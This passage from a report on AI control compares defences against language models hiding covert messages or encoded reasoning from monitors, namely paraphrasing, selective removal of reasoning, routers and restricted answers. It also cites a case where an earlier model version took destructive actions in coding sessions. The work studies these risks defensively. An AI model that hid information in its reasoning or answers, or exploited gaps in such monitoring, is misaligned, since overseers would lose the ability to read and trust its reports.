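Anwar and colleagues, who devised the steganographic gap, argue that such results are hard to interpret. Scores would be equal if the model had encoded nothing, but also if it had encoded something and the paraphraser had failed to remove it, because both copies would then have learned the code. Unequal scores are ambiguous too, since the paraphrases might be harder to imitate. The experiments do make it unlikely that these Claude models' mathematical accuracy depended much on fragile tricks of wording. They provide little evidence about models with a reason to hide something, or about tasks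 other than mathematics.

### Switching reasoning off only for easy tasks

Selective removal keeps reasoning for the tasks that need it. Take an invented workload in which 60% of tasks lose 1 point of accuracy without reasoning and the other 40% lose 30 points. The average losses are:

removal everywhere = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 30 = 12.6 points

removal on the easy tasks alone = 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points

The deployer avoids 95% of the loss if a selector can separate the easy tasks from the hard ones. If the selector wrongly removes reasoning from one hard task in 20, or 2% of all tasks, the average loss doubles, rising by 0.6 points.

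HRBench, the May 2026 comparison by Ning and colleagues, covers three ways of deciding:

- The model decides for itself. Its instructions tell it to think at length about complex problems and answer simple ones directly.
- A router reads the question first and assigns it full reasoning, a limited amount or none. In the version that needed no special training, the model itself did the routing in a separate call with thinking off.
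- The model starts without thinking, and software switches thinking on if it sees signs of uncertainty, such as the word "wait" or a spread of similar probabilities over the next token.

These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B on three of the five tests, with the average number of tokens over all five. The last row uses the version that watches the probabilities:

| Who or what decides | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens |
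|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always think | 85.0% | 70.0% | 54.5% | 16,400 |
| Never think | 86.8% | 53.3% | 53.0% | 5,500 |
| The model | 85.4% | 80.0% | 63.1% | 12,400 |
| A router | 85.8% | 73.3% | 52.0% | 14,300 |
| Signs of uncertainty | 84.8% | 63.3% | 55.6% | 21,200 |

Letting the model decide worked best here, though AIME has only 30 problems, so a 10-point gain is three more correct answers. The router sent about 60% of the MATH-500 problems to the no-thinking mode but saved only 32% of the tokens, presumably because those problems would have needed little reasoning anyway. On AIME it saved 3%.

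Ning and colleagues conclude that routing preserves accuracy. That is true of four of their six models:

| Model | Change in accuracy with the router, in points | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | +2.2 | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +3.2 | 13% |
| gpt-oss-20B | −7.2 | 54% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −12.3 | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +1.5 | 16% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | +3.9 | 17% |

The two exceptions, gpt-oss-20B and Seed-OSS-36B, wrote the least with thinking off. The other models could still reason in the reply when a question was wrongly judged not to need thinking. If the output were limited to the answer, those questions would get no written reasoning, and the losses would probably look more like those of the two exceptions. Even so, Seed-OSS-36B lost roughly half as much with routing as it did when it never thought.

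Training the router helped Qwen3.5-9B, the only model on which the researchers tried it. The best-trained version used 65% fewer tokens than the untrained router, with similar accuracy.

HRBench compares methods for deciding when a model reasons by their accuracy and compute use, but they rank differently as defences. If the deployer suspects the model of hiding information, letting it choose when to reason also lets it choose when it has room for a hidden message. Waiting for signs of uncertainty before switching modes is worse, because the model has already written freely by then. On Qwen3.5-9B, this method also produced more text than reasoning all the time. A separate router that sees only the question gives the model less influence. The router should make a single choice from a fixed list, so that it can't pass hidden messages to the model.

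Hard tasks remain exposed whoever decides which tasks keep their reasoning, because they need many written steps, and those steps contain most of the room for hidden information. In the invented workload, suppose that an easy task takes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and a hard one 10,000. For every 100 tasks, the model would write 60,000 tokens on the 60 easy ones and 400,000 on the 40 hard ones. Removing reasoning from the easy tasks would then remove only 13% of the reasoning text. A deployer who worries that the other 87% might contain hidden information has to withhold it, rewrite it or monitor it, although monitoring also works best on long, necessary reasoning.

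Reasoning can also help with tasks that are easy to get right. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes cutting off records of coding sessions just before the model did something destructive, then letting the model continue from there many times. The model was generally less likely to go through with the action when it deliberated in its thinking block first. These tests used an earlier version of the model that took such actions more often. A selector based only on accuracy might well class deleting a folder as an easy task.

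### Narrowing the answer

None of these measures limits a signal in the answer, so a deployer may want to restrict the answer as well. The restriction reduces accuracy much less when it applies only after the model has reasoned, because the model can work through the problem before it picks a letter.

A few structured fields can replace a free-text explanation. A lender might limit the model's reply to a yes or no, one of eight reason codes and a review date within the next 30 days. This allows 2 × 8 × 30 = 480 different replies, or at most 8.9 bits, while even a short free-text explanation can carry more. The applicant learns less from a reason code than from an explanation, and some cases won't fit any of the eight codes. An extra code could send those cases to a person, and would add almost nothing to the amount of information the reply can carry.

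A defence can remove some of the arbitrary choices in longer answers without removing content. If a model can list ten medicines in any order, the order alone can carry up to 21.8 bits. Software that sorts the list alphabetically removes all of those bits, and the reader loses nothing unless the order meant something. Roger and Greenblatt suggest similar rules for material that is hard to rewrite, such as penalising a model for using an unusual example where a standard one exists, and adopting code standards that leave fewer choices.

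This approach runs out when the customer wants the prose itself. A story with no free choices would be the same story every time.

### The measures compared

The table has separate ratings for covert messages and encoded reasoning because a measure can block one without affecting the other. Gaps against covert messages are more urgent because the models tested by Schulz and colleagues learned to send them much more easily than they learned to encode reasoning. The first row, answer-only output for every task, is for comparison.

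| Measure | Covert messages | Encoded reasoning | Accuracy | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only output everywhere | Leaves room only for short signals in the answer | Leaves no room for written notes, but silent computation continues | Large losses on hard tasks | No reasoning to read |
| Withholding | Keeps the reasoning from outsiders; the answer can still carry a signal | No effect | No loss | Monitor reads everything |
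| One rewrite of the finished reasoning | Removes most of what the wording carries | No effect, because the model has already used its notes | No loss in an answer already given | Unaffected if the monitor reads the original |
| Repeated rewriting during reasoning | Removes most of what the wording carries | Disrupts notes that depend on wording; some may survive | Uncertain, with some loss likely unless the model trains for it | Unaffected if the monitor also reads the original |
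| Selective removal | Same effect as answer-only output, but only on easy tasks | Same effect as answer-only output, but only on easy tasks | Small loss if the selector is accurate | Keeps the reasoning on hard tasks |
| Restricted answer after reasoning | Limits signals in the answer, not in the reasoning | No effect | Little or no loss where the options fit, but a less useful answer | Monitor reads everything |
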